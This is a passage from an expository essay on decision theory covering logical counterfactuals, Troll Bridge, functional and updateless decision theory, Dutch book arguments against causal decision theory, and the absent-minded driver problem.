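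Exploration doesn't help if the troll counts a random crossing as a dumb one. Demski describes an agent that explores and uses logical induction, a method of assigning credences to mathematical statements that improves as the agent finds more proofs. It may cross safely many times, getting 10 each time, before it discovers the argument and stops. A simple learning program that never looks for proofs can keep crossing, as long as it starts out expecting crossing to go well. In a discussion under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski thought it plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would also cross, by discarding hypotheses that do badly. But this wouldn't explain how an agent that reasons about proofs should think about the bridge.

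Some commenters denied that the agent makes a mistake. They argued that anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it start to cross would have to conclude that its logic was inconsistent, and should expect an explosion. Another commenter replied that this is the right conclusion for an observer but the wrong one for an agent deciding what to do. The two sides treat the supposition differently, as the two sentences about Oswald do. The observer supposes that the agent actually crosses and works out what must have led to it. Demski calls the case "the real smoking lesion", since the agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a sign of something wrong with the agent itself.

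Demski's defence of this diagnosis uses chess. A player sees that putting the queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only bad players endanger their queens and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so the player rejects the move. If the move looks bad only because making it would show that the player is bad, the reasoning is circular. The comparison is less convincing for the agent that acts only on proofs, because that agent has an independent reason to stay off the bridge. It is fair for the agent that uses probabilities, whose only reason to think the bridge dangerous is the argument itself.

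Basic conditional probability might still provide a way out, but only in a more radical form than Hájek's, in which the agent rejects the ratio even where it is defined. The chicken rule gives crossing a positive probability, so the ratio is defined, and once the agent has proved Q, the ratio puts the value of crossing at −10. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests basing conditional expectations on bets that are refunded if their condition turns out false. The price of such a bet would depend on what has happened when the condition was true, and a proof alone wouldn't have to change it. If the bridge has never blown up, the agent can keep expecting 10 from crossing.

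The same post also considers an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations are separate but in fact equal, as Demski's betting argument requires. Suppose both expectations for crossing are 10. Under the assumption in step 1 that PA proves Q, the conditional expectation drops to −10, but the counterfactual one can stay at 10. The agent would then still cross for a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. The argument for Q fails at that point, so PA never proves Q and the two expectations remain equal.

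The troll could respond by punishing anyone who crosses while the two expectations differ. Demski thinks this would make the problem unfair, because the troll would then punish everyone who doesn't reason as EDT does, and EDT agents never cross. When the post appeared in 2021, Demski hadn't constructed an agent of either kind. Neither proposal is updateless, so neither is enough to make an agent pay in counterfactual mugging.

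### A different output from the same program

In functional decision theory (FDT), the agent keeps its program fixed and supposes that the program gives a different output, even though this is a contradiction. In the notation of *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the agent asks "What if f(x) = c?" when in fact f(x) = b.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the universe that work out the same sum. Neither affects the other, but if the answer were different, both displays would be different. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way. When an FDT agent considers an action, it supposes that its program outputs that action, changes whatever subjunctively depends on that output, including predictions of it, and holds everything else fixed.

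To do this formally, the agent intervenes on the node for its own decision procedure in a logical graph. This avoids dividing by zero, because the agent can set the node to a value it is certain the node doesn't have. In the five-and-ten problem, it sets the node to "$10" and finds that it gets $10. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent may be nearly certain that the opaque box is full because it is nearly certain that it will take one box. It still doesn't take both, because supposing that its procedure outputs "both" also changes the predicted act.

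All of this requires a correct graph, and nobody has a general method for constructing one. Yudkowsky and Soares first consider an operation that would adjust an agent's credences to any logical supposition, true or false, but concede that it isn't clear how to define it. They call the lack of an account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Soares and Fallenstein likewise say that no fully satisfactory formalisation of logical counterfactuals exists, and they aren't sure one is possible. MacDermott and colleagues were still asking for one in 2023.

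Soares and Fallenstein give examples of what such a theory would have to settle. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even when someone has rewritten it in another programming language or deliberately disguised it. It would also have to deal with an opponent that copies its act 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, and with programs that merely resemble its own. If a program gives an output that logic rules out, some law of logic has to fail, but it is unclear which one or how its failure would affect other programs.

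Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably contradictory. An FDT agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's output did, and people seem to handle these fairly well. But mathematicians can reason this way about an open conjecture because they don't know the answer. Once they have a proof, supposing the opposite leads to a contradiction in a few lines. The comparison therefore gives this view some support when the agent hasn't worked out its own output, but much less when it has.

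### A different program

One might avoid the contradiction by having the agent suppose that it runs a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT in which the agent asks how well it would do if it ran some other function, then imitates the best one. They reject it because of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has predicted the agent's actual function. If the agent supposes that only its own function is different, the prediction stays the same and the agent takes both boxes. To get the right answer, it has to suppose that the predictor treats the actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the contradiction.

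Jessica Taylor proposes letting the whole history change along with the program. Suppose a robot reads its source code, finds that it is A, and takes the left path. Taylor argues that if it had taken the right path, its code would have been something else, say B, and it would have read B. Its programmers would have written B because of something earlier, such as a different random event or initial state of the universe. This supposition is consistent. A proof that A takes $5 also does no harm in the five-and-ten problem, because an agent that supposes it takes $10 is no longer supposing that its code is A.

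On this view, what an agent learns about its own code depends on its policy, just as what it sees in transparent Newcomb does. So Taylor thinks the proposal goes naturally with updateless decision theory, where the agent compares policies as if it didn't yet know its code. Taylor acknowledges that this makes the analysis harder, because an observation can then depend on later acts, and doesn't claim to have a finished theory.

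Demski objects that the most likely world where the agent has a different program may be very unlike the actual one. Suppose the agent has faced the five-and-ten problem many times and has learned to take $10. When it supposes that it takes $5 this time, it has to consider worlds containing a program that would do so after such a history. Such programs are rare, and their worlds may be unusual in other ways. If taking the $5 bill yields $1,000 in one in ten of these worlds and $5 in the rest, the agent values taking it at 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $5 = $104.50. This is more than $10, so the agent takes the $5 bill because of a payoff that occurs only in worlds unlike its own.

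Demski thinks this could happen repeatedly. Some possible programs normally take $10 but, after at least ten rounds, take $5 whenever they have done so in no more than a tenth of the rounds so far. When the agent has taken $5 that rarely, one of these programs would take $5 in its position. If some of these programs are in very rich worlds, the agent takes $5 until it has done so in more than a tenth of the rounds, so it never learns to take $10 much more than 90% of the time. Demski admits that this result is far from obvious, since Taylor hasn't specified how the agent would weigh such worlds.

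Taylor replied that every account has to suppose something odd here. It is hard to imagine that a program built to maximise money takes $5 because that maximises money, and easier to imagine that it isn't a perfect maximiser. This is a good reason to think Taylor's supposition is more coherent, but it doesn't address Demski's worry about the advice. If we instead suppose an impossible world where only the output changes, $10 at least comes out above $5. Demski came to find the proposal more plausible during the exchange but still expected it to fail in this way.

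Another commenter suggested supposing a program exactly like A except that it gives a different output in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of the idea. It removes the tempting worlds because the rewards stay as they are. But Taylor also noted that a program with a special case might count as "stupid", and a troll could punish it for that. This version also has trouble with Newcomb's problem. If the predictor has a copy of A and the supposition alters only the agent, the prediction stays fixed and the agent takes both boxes. If the programmers wrote the altered program before the predictor copied it, the prediction changes, but then the agent has to suppose a reason they wrote it, and that reason may have changed other things too.

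## Sure-loss arguments and consistency over time

Neither imagining that its program gives an impossible output nor imagining a different program gives the agent a settled way to suppose an act it won't perform. Sure-loss arguments can address the problem without a theory of supposing. Whatever "if I did this" means, the agent assigns a number to it and will bet on that number, so we can ask which numbers would let a bookmaker guarantee the agent a loss.

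### What a Dutch book is meant to show

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has a credence of 0.51 in a proposition and 0.51 in its negation. It will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the proposition is true, and the same for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. If it buys both, it pays $1.02 and gets back $1 whether or not the proposition is true.

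The sure-loss argument goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is still debate about what he meant to prove by it. On a common reading, the loss shows that the agent has put two prices on the same thing, here a guaranteed dollar. Few philosophers worry about actual bookmakers.

The bets can also come at different times. The figures in an example from Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, fit an agent that has a credence of 0.2 in E and 0.5 in S given E, but will move to 0.6 in S if it learns E. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for 2 cents that pays 10 cents if E is true. The bookmaker also buys from it, for 50 cents, a bet that pays $1 if S is true and is called off if E is false. If E is false, the agent loses the 2 cents it paid for the ticket. If E is true, it gains 8 cents on the ticket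 but loses 10 cents by buying back the second bet for 60 cents, so it again loses 2 cents overall.

Arguments like this support updating by conditional probability, but an updateless agent avoids the loss without updating. Under its prior, a policy of paying 60 cents for the bet after learning E has an expected value of 0.2 × ($0.50 − $0.60), or −2 cents, so the agent doesn't adopt it.

### Two prices for the same act

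In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), Demski guessed that a bookmaker could exploit an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. A first version of the argument followed in 2019 and a more careful one in 2020. In the argument, "CDT" means any rule that evaluates acts by counterfactuals, whether or not these are causal in the ordinary sense.

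Such an agent uses conditional probabilities when it bets in advance on what will happen if it acts a certain way, treating its act like any other uncertain event, but it uses counterfactual probabilities when it chooses how to act.

For example, in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing has a conditional value of $990,000 and a counterfactual value of $500,000 for an agent that gives it a credence of one half. The bookmaker writes a certificate that applies only if the agent takes one box. It pays the agent's winnings minus $500,000, all divided by 100,000 to keep the stakes small. The holder gains $5 if the agent takes one box and finds it full, loses $5 if the agent finds it empty, and gets nothing if the agent takes both.

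1. Just before the decision, the bookmaker offers the certificate for $1. The agent values it at 0.5 × (0.99 × $5 − 0.01 × $5) = $2.45 and buys it.
2. The bookmaker then offers to take it back for 50 cents, as part of the decision itself. The agent now has four options, since it can combine either act with selling or keeping the certificate.
3. If the agent supposes counterfactually that it takes one box, the box is as likely to be empty as full. The certificate is worth $0, and selling it brings in 50 cents.
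4. If the agent supposes that it takes both boxes, the certificate doesn't apply. Selling it again brings in 50 cents.
5. The agent therefore sells, whichever act it chooses. It has paid $1 and got 50 cents back.

In the general case, the certificate likewise pays the difference between the utility the agent gets and the utility it counterfactually expects from the act, with the sign chosen so that the holder bets on the conditional expectation. If the counterfactual and conditional expectations are equal, the certificate is worth nothing to the agent at either time, so the bookmaker cannot profit from selling it.

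Demski argues that the agent makes no observation between the two offers, although it assumes that it performs an act when it considers that act. Even if this assumption counted as learning, Demski adds, it wouldn't excuse the loss. An agent may reasonably buy a bet and sell it after bad news, but it shouldn't buy one that it knows it will sell at a loss whatever the news. The bookmaker has no inside information either. It sets the prices using only the agent's two expectations and the agent's credence in the act, all of which the agent knows.

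The argument assumes that the bets affect nothing else. For example, the agent must not think that buying the certificate changes what it will later choose. Most Dutch book arguments make a similar assumption, but it is harder to justify when the bets are about the agent's own acts.

The loss also depends on the agent's credence in one-boxing. When that credence is one half, the bookmaker can take almost $2.45. The same recipe yields about 10 cents at 1% and about one cent at 0.1%. At zero it yields nothing, because nobody would pay for a certificate that is certain not to apply (and the conditional expectation is undefined).

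Causal decision theorists can reply that the argument covers only acts with positive probability. An agent that knows it follows CDT may be certain that it will take both boxes, and its causal and conditional expectations for two-boxing agree. Demski answers that real agents are seldom certain of what they will do, and that a theory of rational choice should give good advice even to agents that don't already follow it. Demski also tried to extend the argument to acts of probability zero by stipulating a conditional expectation for them. The bookmaker then pays the agent to take the certificate and charges the agent to return it. This isn't a Dutch book, since an agent that never performs the act never has to pay. But CDT still ranks performing the act and paying to cancel the certificate above performing the act without canceling.

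### The cosmic-ray objection

Demski's first version placed the bets differently. It used Death in Damascus, in which Death's appointment book always correctly names the city where the agent will be tomorrow, and Death waits there. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Suppose it is evenly divided, so that each city has a counterfactual survival probability of one half. As part of its choice, it can give up 1 unit of utility for a bet that returns 3 if it survives. It takes the bet because those probabilities give an expected gain of 0.5. Once it has acted, it is sure that Death is in the same city, so it accepts 0.5 in return for giving up 3 if it survives. The two payoffs of 3 cancel, and the agent has lost 0.5 whether or not it survives.

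A commenter objected that this works only in cases of that kind. Suppose that going left is worth 0 and going right is worth −10, and that almost nothing would make the agent go right except a cosmic ray, which would lose it another 1,000. The counterfactual value of going right is about −10 and the conditional value is about −1,010. To profit from this difference by the first method, the bookmaker has to get the agent to go right, for example by charging it 1 and paying it 12 if it goes right and no ray has struck. But going right is then worth about 1, so an undamaged agent would choose it over going left. Going right is therefore no longer evidence of a ray, and the two values become too close for the bookmaker to profit.

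In the 2020 version, the bookmaker avoids this problem by selling the certificate first, and so never needs the agent to go right. If a ray has a one-in-a-million chance of striking, the counterfactual value of going right is −10.001. The bookmaker can then sell a certificate that applies only if the agent goes right, paying 999.999 if a ray has struck and costing the holder 0.001 otherwise. This certificate is worth about a thousandth of a unit before the decision and exactly zero within it, so the agent sells it back for less than it paid and takes a small but certain loss.

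The loss is certain if the agent sells in every case, but an agent that a ray has damaged might keep the certificate and collect. Another commenter raised the same difficulty for agents that explore at random, arguing that the certificate gets its value from occasions when the agent isn't doing what CDT recommends, so it may not be foolish to buy it and then sell it on other occasions. Demski replies that the agent may avoid the loss, but only by departing from CDT's advice, because CDT recommends selling even when the agent explores. That seems right, but it changes the conclusion from a claim about what the agent loses to a claim that CDT gives self-defeating advice.

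### A sale of two boxes

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case that needs no specially written certificate. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

The box the buyer takes contains money only if the seller was wrong. Buying therefore has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so an agent that follows EDT doesn't buy.

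CDT recommends buying. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box, respectively. The first box contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one is ½ or more. Buying that box has a counterfactual value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Once the buyer has paid, however, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

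Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that for 20 cents she won't make the offer. The buyer, at that point, views its Tuesday purchase as it would anyone else's and expects to lose 25 cents on it. It pays the 20 cents, although it could have kept all its money by refusing both offers. It would pay even if it followed EDT on Monday, as long as it expected to follow CDT on Tuesday.

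The seller doesn't need to know more than the buyer, since a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes without telling her. The prediction doesn't need to be very accurate either. If it is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. The buyer then values the better box at $1.05 or more, but it is worth 94.5 cents on average.

### How causal decision theorists reply

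Causal decision theorists can deny that anyone could predict them this well. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point to a computer program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people online. By October 2020 it had played about 2.2 million rounds and had won 61% more often than it had lost. A buyer who tossed a coin would be harder to predict, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking the better box. The seller could also leave both boxes empty if she saw the buyer take out a coin. A deterministic program can't make itself unpredictable to a seller who has read its code.

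A second reply is that the loss is real but doesn't matter. CDT's advice already changes in Newcomb's problem once the predictor has examined the agent, and its defenders say this is because the agent can no longer influence the boxes' contents. That explanation doesn't apply to the sale, because the prediction precedes both choices and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer changes its mind only because Tuesday's choice is now the one it is making.

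Others repair CDT. Schwarz does this in *A dutch book against CDT?* for a sequence of bets due to Arif Ahmed. The agent may press a button that costs it $1 if someone predicted it would press and gives it $1 if they predicted it wouldn't. It can then bet that the prediction was right, gaining 50 cents if so and losing $1.50 if not. Pressing and betting loses 50 cents for certain. Schwarz points out that three states of mind are stable: expecting to press, which is worth −$0.50, expecting not to press, which is worth $0.50, and being evenly undecided, which is worth nothing. If CDT requires the agent to settle on the best of these, it doesn't press and loses nothing.

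This remedy doesn't help with the sale. An agent that expects to buy one box prefers the other, and an agent that expects to buy nothing thinks both boxes are probably full, so it prefers to buy one. No single option is stable, and the agent remains undecided between two purchases that each lose 25 cents on average.

*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) appeals to caution in a closely related case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. An envelope holds $40 and two boxes hold $100 between them. The predictor puts the whole $100 in one box if it expects the agent to take the other, and splits it evenly if it expects the agent to take the envelope. An agent who follows ordinary CDT never takes the envelope, because the boxes are worth $50 on average. A cautious agent who uses a rule that squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome can value each box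 at only $31.25 and take the envelope. In Spencer's sequel, the agent can accept $35 to avoid this choice, much like the offer on Monday, but the cautious agent has no reason to accept.

But Solomon grants that an agent sufficiently sure of taking the envelope will still prefer a box, and this matters in the sale. Suppose the buyer is sure it will decline, and the seller's errors are split evenly between the other two predictions. Each box is then full with probability 0.875. Even under the cautious rule, buying is worth 3 × 0.875² − 1, or about $1.30, so the buyer can't settle on declining.

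Another repair has the agent choose a whole plan. Rothfus (2022) proposes such a rule in *A plan-based causal decision theory* to deal with Spencer's sequel. A buyer that plans this way won't pay the 20 cents on Monday, because buying nothing is plainly better. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that it will still buy a box in the original sale, where there is only one choice to plan. They also ask when the planning should start. If the agent adopts the plan it would have chosen at its first decision, then having to decide on Thursday, before the prediction, whether to eat a peppermint can change whether it one-boxes on Saturday.

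An updateless agent evaluates decision rules from its prior, so it doesn't need to be returned to an earlier point of view. If the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule, as in the graphs of MacDermott and colleagues, a rule of buying is worth −25 cents, so the agent declines. It avoids the loss because the prediction depends on its rule, and planning alone doesn't create that dependence.

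### What this requires of the conditional

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the sale a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. Demski takes the 2020 argument to show only that the two expectations should agree for any act the agent might take. That doesn't make EDT right, and Demski still prefers to keep the two expectations separate because of Troll Bridge.

The sure-loss argument also doesn't show which expectation the agent should revise. In the smoking problem, a bookmaker can exploit an agent that considers smoking harmless when it chooses but bad news when it bets. The agent could prevent this either by giving up smoking or by accepting the tickle defence and no longer treating smoking as bad news.

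Two agents can correctly predict the results of the acts they take and still disagree about what to do. Demski's 2018 post shows this with XOR blackmail. On receiving the letter, a CDT agent refuses to pay and an EDT agent pays, and each correctly predicts the result of its own act. They disagree about acts they never perform, so bets on those acts are never settled and the agents never observe results that could correct their predictions.

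For an updateless agent, the corresponding constraint applies to policies. In the story of the boisterous and reserved families, updateless CDT values a policy of dancing at $450 and updateless EDT values it at $720. If the agent might adopt either policy, a bookmaker could write the same sort of certificate on its dancing. The argument would then require the two values to agree, but it wouldn't determine where the agent should get its beliefs about how the money depends on its policy.

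### EDT also reverses its plans

Demski soon had a more basic doubt. A Dutch book over time shows that an agent's earlier and later judgements conflict. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, another of Schwarz's posts, says that ideally the plans an agent could rationally settle on in advance are exactly those it could rationally carry out step by step. EDT doesn't meet this ideal either.

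An agent's earlier and later rankings of its acts agree when payoffs depend only on the acts it actually performs. Suppose all possible sequences of observations and acts are drawn as a tree. An act then affects only what follows on its own branch. Its contribution to expected utility, calculated at the start, is the probability of reaching that branch multiplied by the expected utility the agent will later assign to the act. That probability is the same for every act available there, so it doesn't change their ranking. This argument covers the ordinary Newcomb problem but not transparent Newcomb, counterfactual mugging or XOR blackmail, where what the agent would do on one branch affects its payoff on another.

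In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) gives a case with a large difference in winnings. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows it to the agent, and the agent says "Up" or "Down". A demon that can predict the agent's strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed.

| Coin | Agent says | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
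| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails | Down | 44 | 0 |

On heads, the agent says "Up". On tails, an agent that follows EDT reasons that if it says "Up", the demon will have predicted "Up" for both heads and tails and will guess blindly, so the agent will average 34. If it says "Down", the demon will have predicted that and will guess correctly, so the agent will get 44. It therefore says "Down". But "Up" is then a sure sign of heads, so the agent gets only 40 when the coin lands heads and averages 42 overall. An agent that always said "Up" would average 220 on heads and 34 on tails, or 127 overall.

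On Gallow's version of CDT, the agent always says "Up". Weatherson doesn't count this in the theory's favour, since the agent's reasoning on tails doesn't involve the 400. If the prize were 50, the agent would still say "Up" and would earn less than an EDT agent. An updateless agent compares the two strategies using its prior, so it says "Up" on tails only if the prize exceeds 60.

Before the toss, the agent that follows EDT would also choose the better strategy and would pay for a way to stick to it. Demski therefore asked in 2019 why one should single out the kind of inconsistency that CDT shows and EDT avoids. If the fault is a conflict between earlier and later judgements, the remedy is a theory without such conflicts, and the argument supports UDT rather than EDT.

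### The absent-minded driver

An updating agent may still be able to carry out the updateless plan if it isn't sure where it is. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard example in 1997. A driver will pass two exits that look alike, and on reaching one can't remember whether there was another before it. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver can't plan to take only the second exit, but can randomise. Continuing with probability *p* at each exit is worth

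4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which is highest when *p* is 2/3. The plan is then worth 4/3.

A driver at an exit needs credences about which exit it is. There are two well-known ways to assign them:

- On the self-indication assumption (SIA), credence in being at a given point is proportional to how often, on average, one would be there.
- On the self-sampling assumption (SSA), in the version used here, each possible history keeps its ordinary probability, given that one makes this observation at some point in it. One then divides that probability equally among the points in the history where one makes it.

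The names "thirding" and "halfing" come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, where experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she doesn't remember the first waking at the second. On waking, her credence in heads is 1/3 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives the general rule for thirding, in which the credence in being at a point is the probability of reaching it divided by the expected number of visits to all the points that look like it.

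With the best plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second 2/3 of the time. SIA therefore gives a credence of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first exit. A driver that follows CDT considers what would happen if it continued this once and kept to the plan at any other exit. Continuing at the first exit would take it to the second, where it would expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing at the second would get it 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Exiting is also worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, so the driver is indifferent and can keep randomising as planned.

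A driver that follows EDT treats its choice as determining what it does at both exits, so it needs the other assumption, SSA. Under SSA, it divides each history's probability among the exits in that history. Adding the shares back together gives the original expected payoff, 4*p* − 3*p*², so the driver chooses *p* = 2/3.

| | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in being at the first exit, given the plan | 3/5 | 2/3 |
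| CDT: value of continuing now | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| CDT: value of exiting now | 1.6 | 1.33 |
| EDT: best probability of continuing | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The other two combinations lead an agent to abandon the plan. EDT with SIA does so because it counts the second waking twice, as *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows with a version of Sleeping Beauty. Saying "Left" pays 5 on heads, and saying "Right" pays 2 at each waking on tails. In advance, always saying "Left" is worth 2.5 and always saying "Right" is worth 2. On waking, an evidential thirder values "Left" at 1/3 × 5 and "Right" at 2/3 × 2 × 2, so she says "Right". The second waking raises both her credence in tails and the payoff she expects if the coin landed tails.

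Piccione and Rubinstein proved that an agent using CDT with SIA can always keep to a best advance plan in problems of this kind, and Jessica Taylor gave a version for agents that make several different observations. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) cites a similar result by Robert Aumann and colleagues and applies it to negotiators who lose track of time.

The result extends to predictors that run simulations. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, Omega simulates its request when the coin lands heads. An agent that hears the request is then either the real agent on tails or the simulated agent on heads, and it gives each a credence of one half. If it cares about the real agent's money in both cases, paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. An updateless agent would calculate the same value, but this agent has updated on everything it has seen. It pays because it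 can no longer infer from the request how the coin fell.

### Why the three theories are not equivalent

In 2019 Demski summarised these results by saying that CDT with SIA, EDT with SSA and UDT 1.0 were the same theory. Wei Dai refuted this by changing the driver's payoffs to 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for taking the second, and 2 for driving past both. The driver should obviously continue both times.

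Suppose, however, that a driver following CDT with SIA expects always to exit. It must then be at the first exit, since it would never reach the second. If it continued just this once, it would exit at the next opportunity and get 0 instead of 1. So it exits, as it expected. Continuing both times is also stable, but the theory gives the driver no reason to prefer it.

The reason is that the driver in effect checks whether a slightly different policy would be better. With the original payoffs, continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*), and 4 − 6*p* is the slope of the plan's value, 4*p* − 3*p*². Cooper and colleagues prove a general version of this. The best policy passes such a check because no small change improves it, but so does any policy that is merely better than its neighbours. With Dai's payoffs, a plan is worth 1 − *p* + 2*p*². This falls at first as *p* rises from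 0, so a driver at *p* = 0 stays there and gets 1, although it would get 2 at *p* = 1.

The same reasoning can also lead away from a bad policy. *Imperfect-Recall Games*, a 2024 paper on the complexity of such problems, considers a driver whose home is at the second exit. It notes that if the driver expects to always exit, then under CDT it should continue once, since it can only be at the first exit.

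EDT with SSA handles Dai's case because it considers changing the driver's action at both exits together. It can still fail when the agent has to coordinate its responses to different observations, because it considers changing the response to one observation while holding the rest of the policy fixed. Dai therefore ranked EDT with SSA below UDT 1.0 but above CDT with SIA, and thought that some problems require choosing a whole policy, as UDT 1.1 does. Demski accepted the correction.

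These pairings are also vulnerable to Dutch books. In *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, Korzukhin (2020) constructs one in a generalised Sleeping Beauty problem against causal thirders, the pairing that kept the driver to the plan. Christopher Hitchcock had already found one against causal halfers, and Rachael Briggs had found one against evidential thirders. Korzukhin concludes that Beauty should be a halfer and that CDT is at fault. But *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* shows that evidential halfers can be led away from the best advance plan, because an act can also be evidence about what the agent does on other, similar observations.

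The approach also requires the agent to be uncertain about where it is, so if a predictor reasons about the agent without simulating it, the agent has to treat the prediction as a place where it might be. Cooper and colleagues show how to do this for a wide range of predictors, including some that respond to the agent's policy in quite complicated ways. But in some problems where a tiny change of policy abruptly changes a predictor's response, no reasonable way of assigning self-locating credences makes CDT compatible with the best plan.

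Demski had hoped that the equation would also show where counterfactuals come from. An agent can run its own code on an observation it hasn't made and record the answer. In repeated rounds of transparent Newcomb, it could notice that whenever its code would take both boxes on seeing them full, the large box is empty. It would then learn about acts it never performs. Demski didn't find an algorithm that combined these two sources of data. A note later added to the post by Demski withdrew support for its general direction, though not for most of its particular observations.

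## Whether judging policies and judging acts are rival tasks

An agent that plans to pay Omega and then refuses when the time comes seems to disagree with itself. One can deny this by saying that UDT ranks policies, while CDT and EDT rank acts. The best policy might then include an act that isn't the best act, and none of the theories would be wrong. In *Coherent care*, Demski attributes this view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, based on conversations, and finds a similar view in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019).

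### What MacAskill proposes

MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right, from a decision procedure, the method an agent uses to choose. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules such as not bringing the queen out early. MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are really defending a decision procedure, and concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT", which are criteria of rightness for acts.

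MacAskill's alternative, Global CDT, applies CDT to anything one can evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can then be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates.

This resembles the view Demski describes, but it doesn't endorse UDT or FDT as a theory of policies. MacAskill thinks the best procedure depends on the world (if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, any other theory would be better) and that for humans it would be a collection of rough heuristics. Global CDT also ranks characters by what they cause. MacAskill's reasons for being a cooperator are that the game may be repeated or that others can tell what sort of person one is. Neither reason applies to a single game against a distant twin, where FDT still cooperates.

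The two approaches can still disagree about updating when both judge dispositions instead of acts. In counterfactual mugging, Global CDT approves of a disposition to pay before Omega makes its prediction but disapproves of it once Omega has asked for payment, while UDT approves of it at both times.

MacAskill also doubts that an agent should judge by its prior. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. MacAskill thinks an agent that goes by its prior would still choose avocado. Demski replied in a comment that UDT evaluates policies, which specify a response to each possible observation. If the sandwich you like is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and your prior gives avocado a 60% chance of being the one you like, then the policy of choosing whichever you turn out to like has an expected value of 1, compared with 0.6 for always choosing avocado.

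MacAskill's Bomb is a harder case for UDT. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because she predicted that you would take Right. You should take Right according to CDT and EDT, but Left according to FDT. MacAskill thinks taking Left violates the basic principle that an agent certain of the situation and the payoffs should choose the act with the highest payoff.

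A policy of taking Left has a 10^−24 risk of death on the prior, while a policy of taking Right costs $100, so taking Left is the better policy unless dying is as bad as losing 10^26 dollars. A commenter noted that this depends on what the predictor's simulation of you sees. If it sees no bomb, your response to seeing one doesn't affect the prediction, and an agent using UDT also takes Right.

Demski replied in 2019 that every decision problem should come with a definite way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under that whole arrangement. On this view the many cases where Left is empty count, though someone looking at the bomb may wonder why they matter.

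### Advice about commitment

A related proposal treats updateless advice as advice about commitment. Most people agree that if a good predictor blackmails only those it expects to pay, you should bind yourself in advance to refuse. You could make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. In Parfit's desert case, someone who has made this commitment pays the driver after reaching the city. They can admit that paying no longer benefits them and still pay, because they keep their commitments.

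This makes the advice easier to accept, since it doesn't require believing that anyone can change the past. But a causal decision theorist has no reason to make the commitment for predictions that are already settled, whereas under UDT you should act as if you had committed in time.

One can extend the commitment to such cases by asking what would have been good to promise earlier. But you may never have considered the question about the digit of pi before, and the chance that the digit was even was never one half. You would have to imagine making the promise with credences you may never have held, as UDT already requires with its prior. You would also need to know what would have followed from the promise, which takes a conditional that the proposal doesn't supply.

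### A problem that takes a decision rule as input

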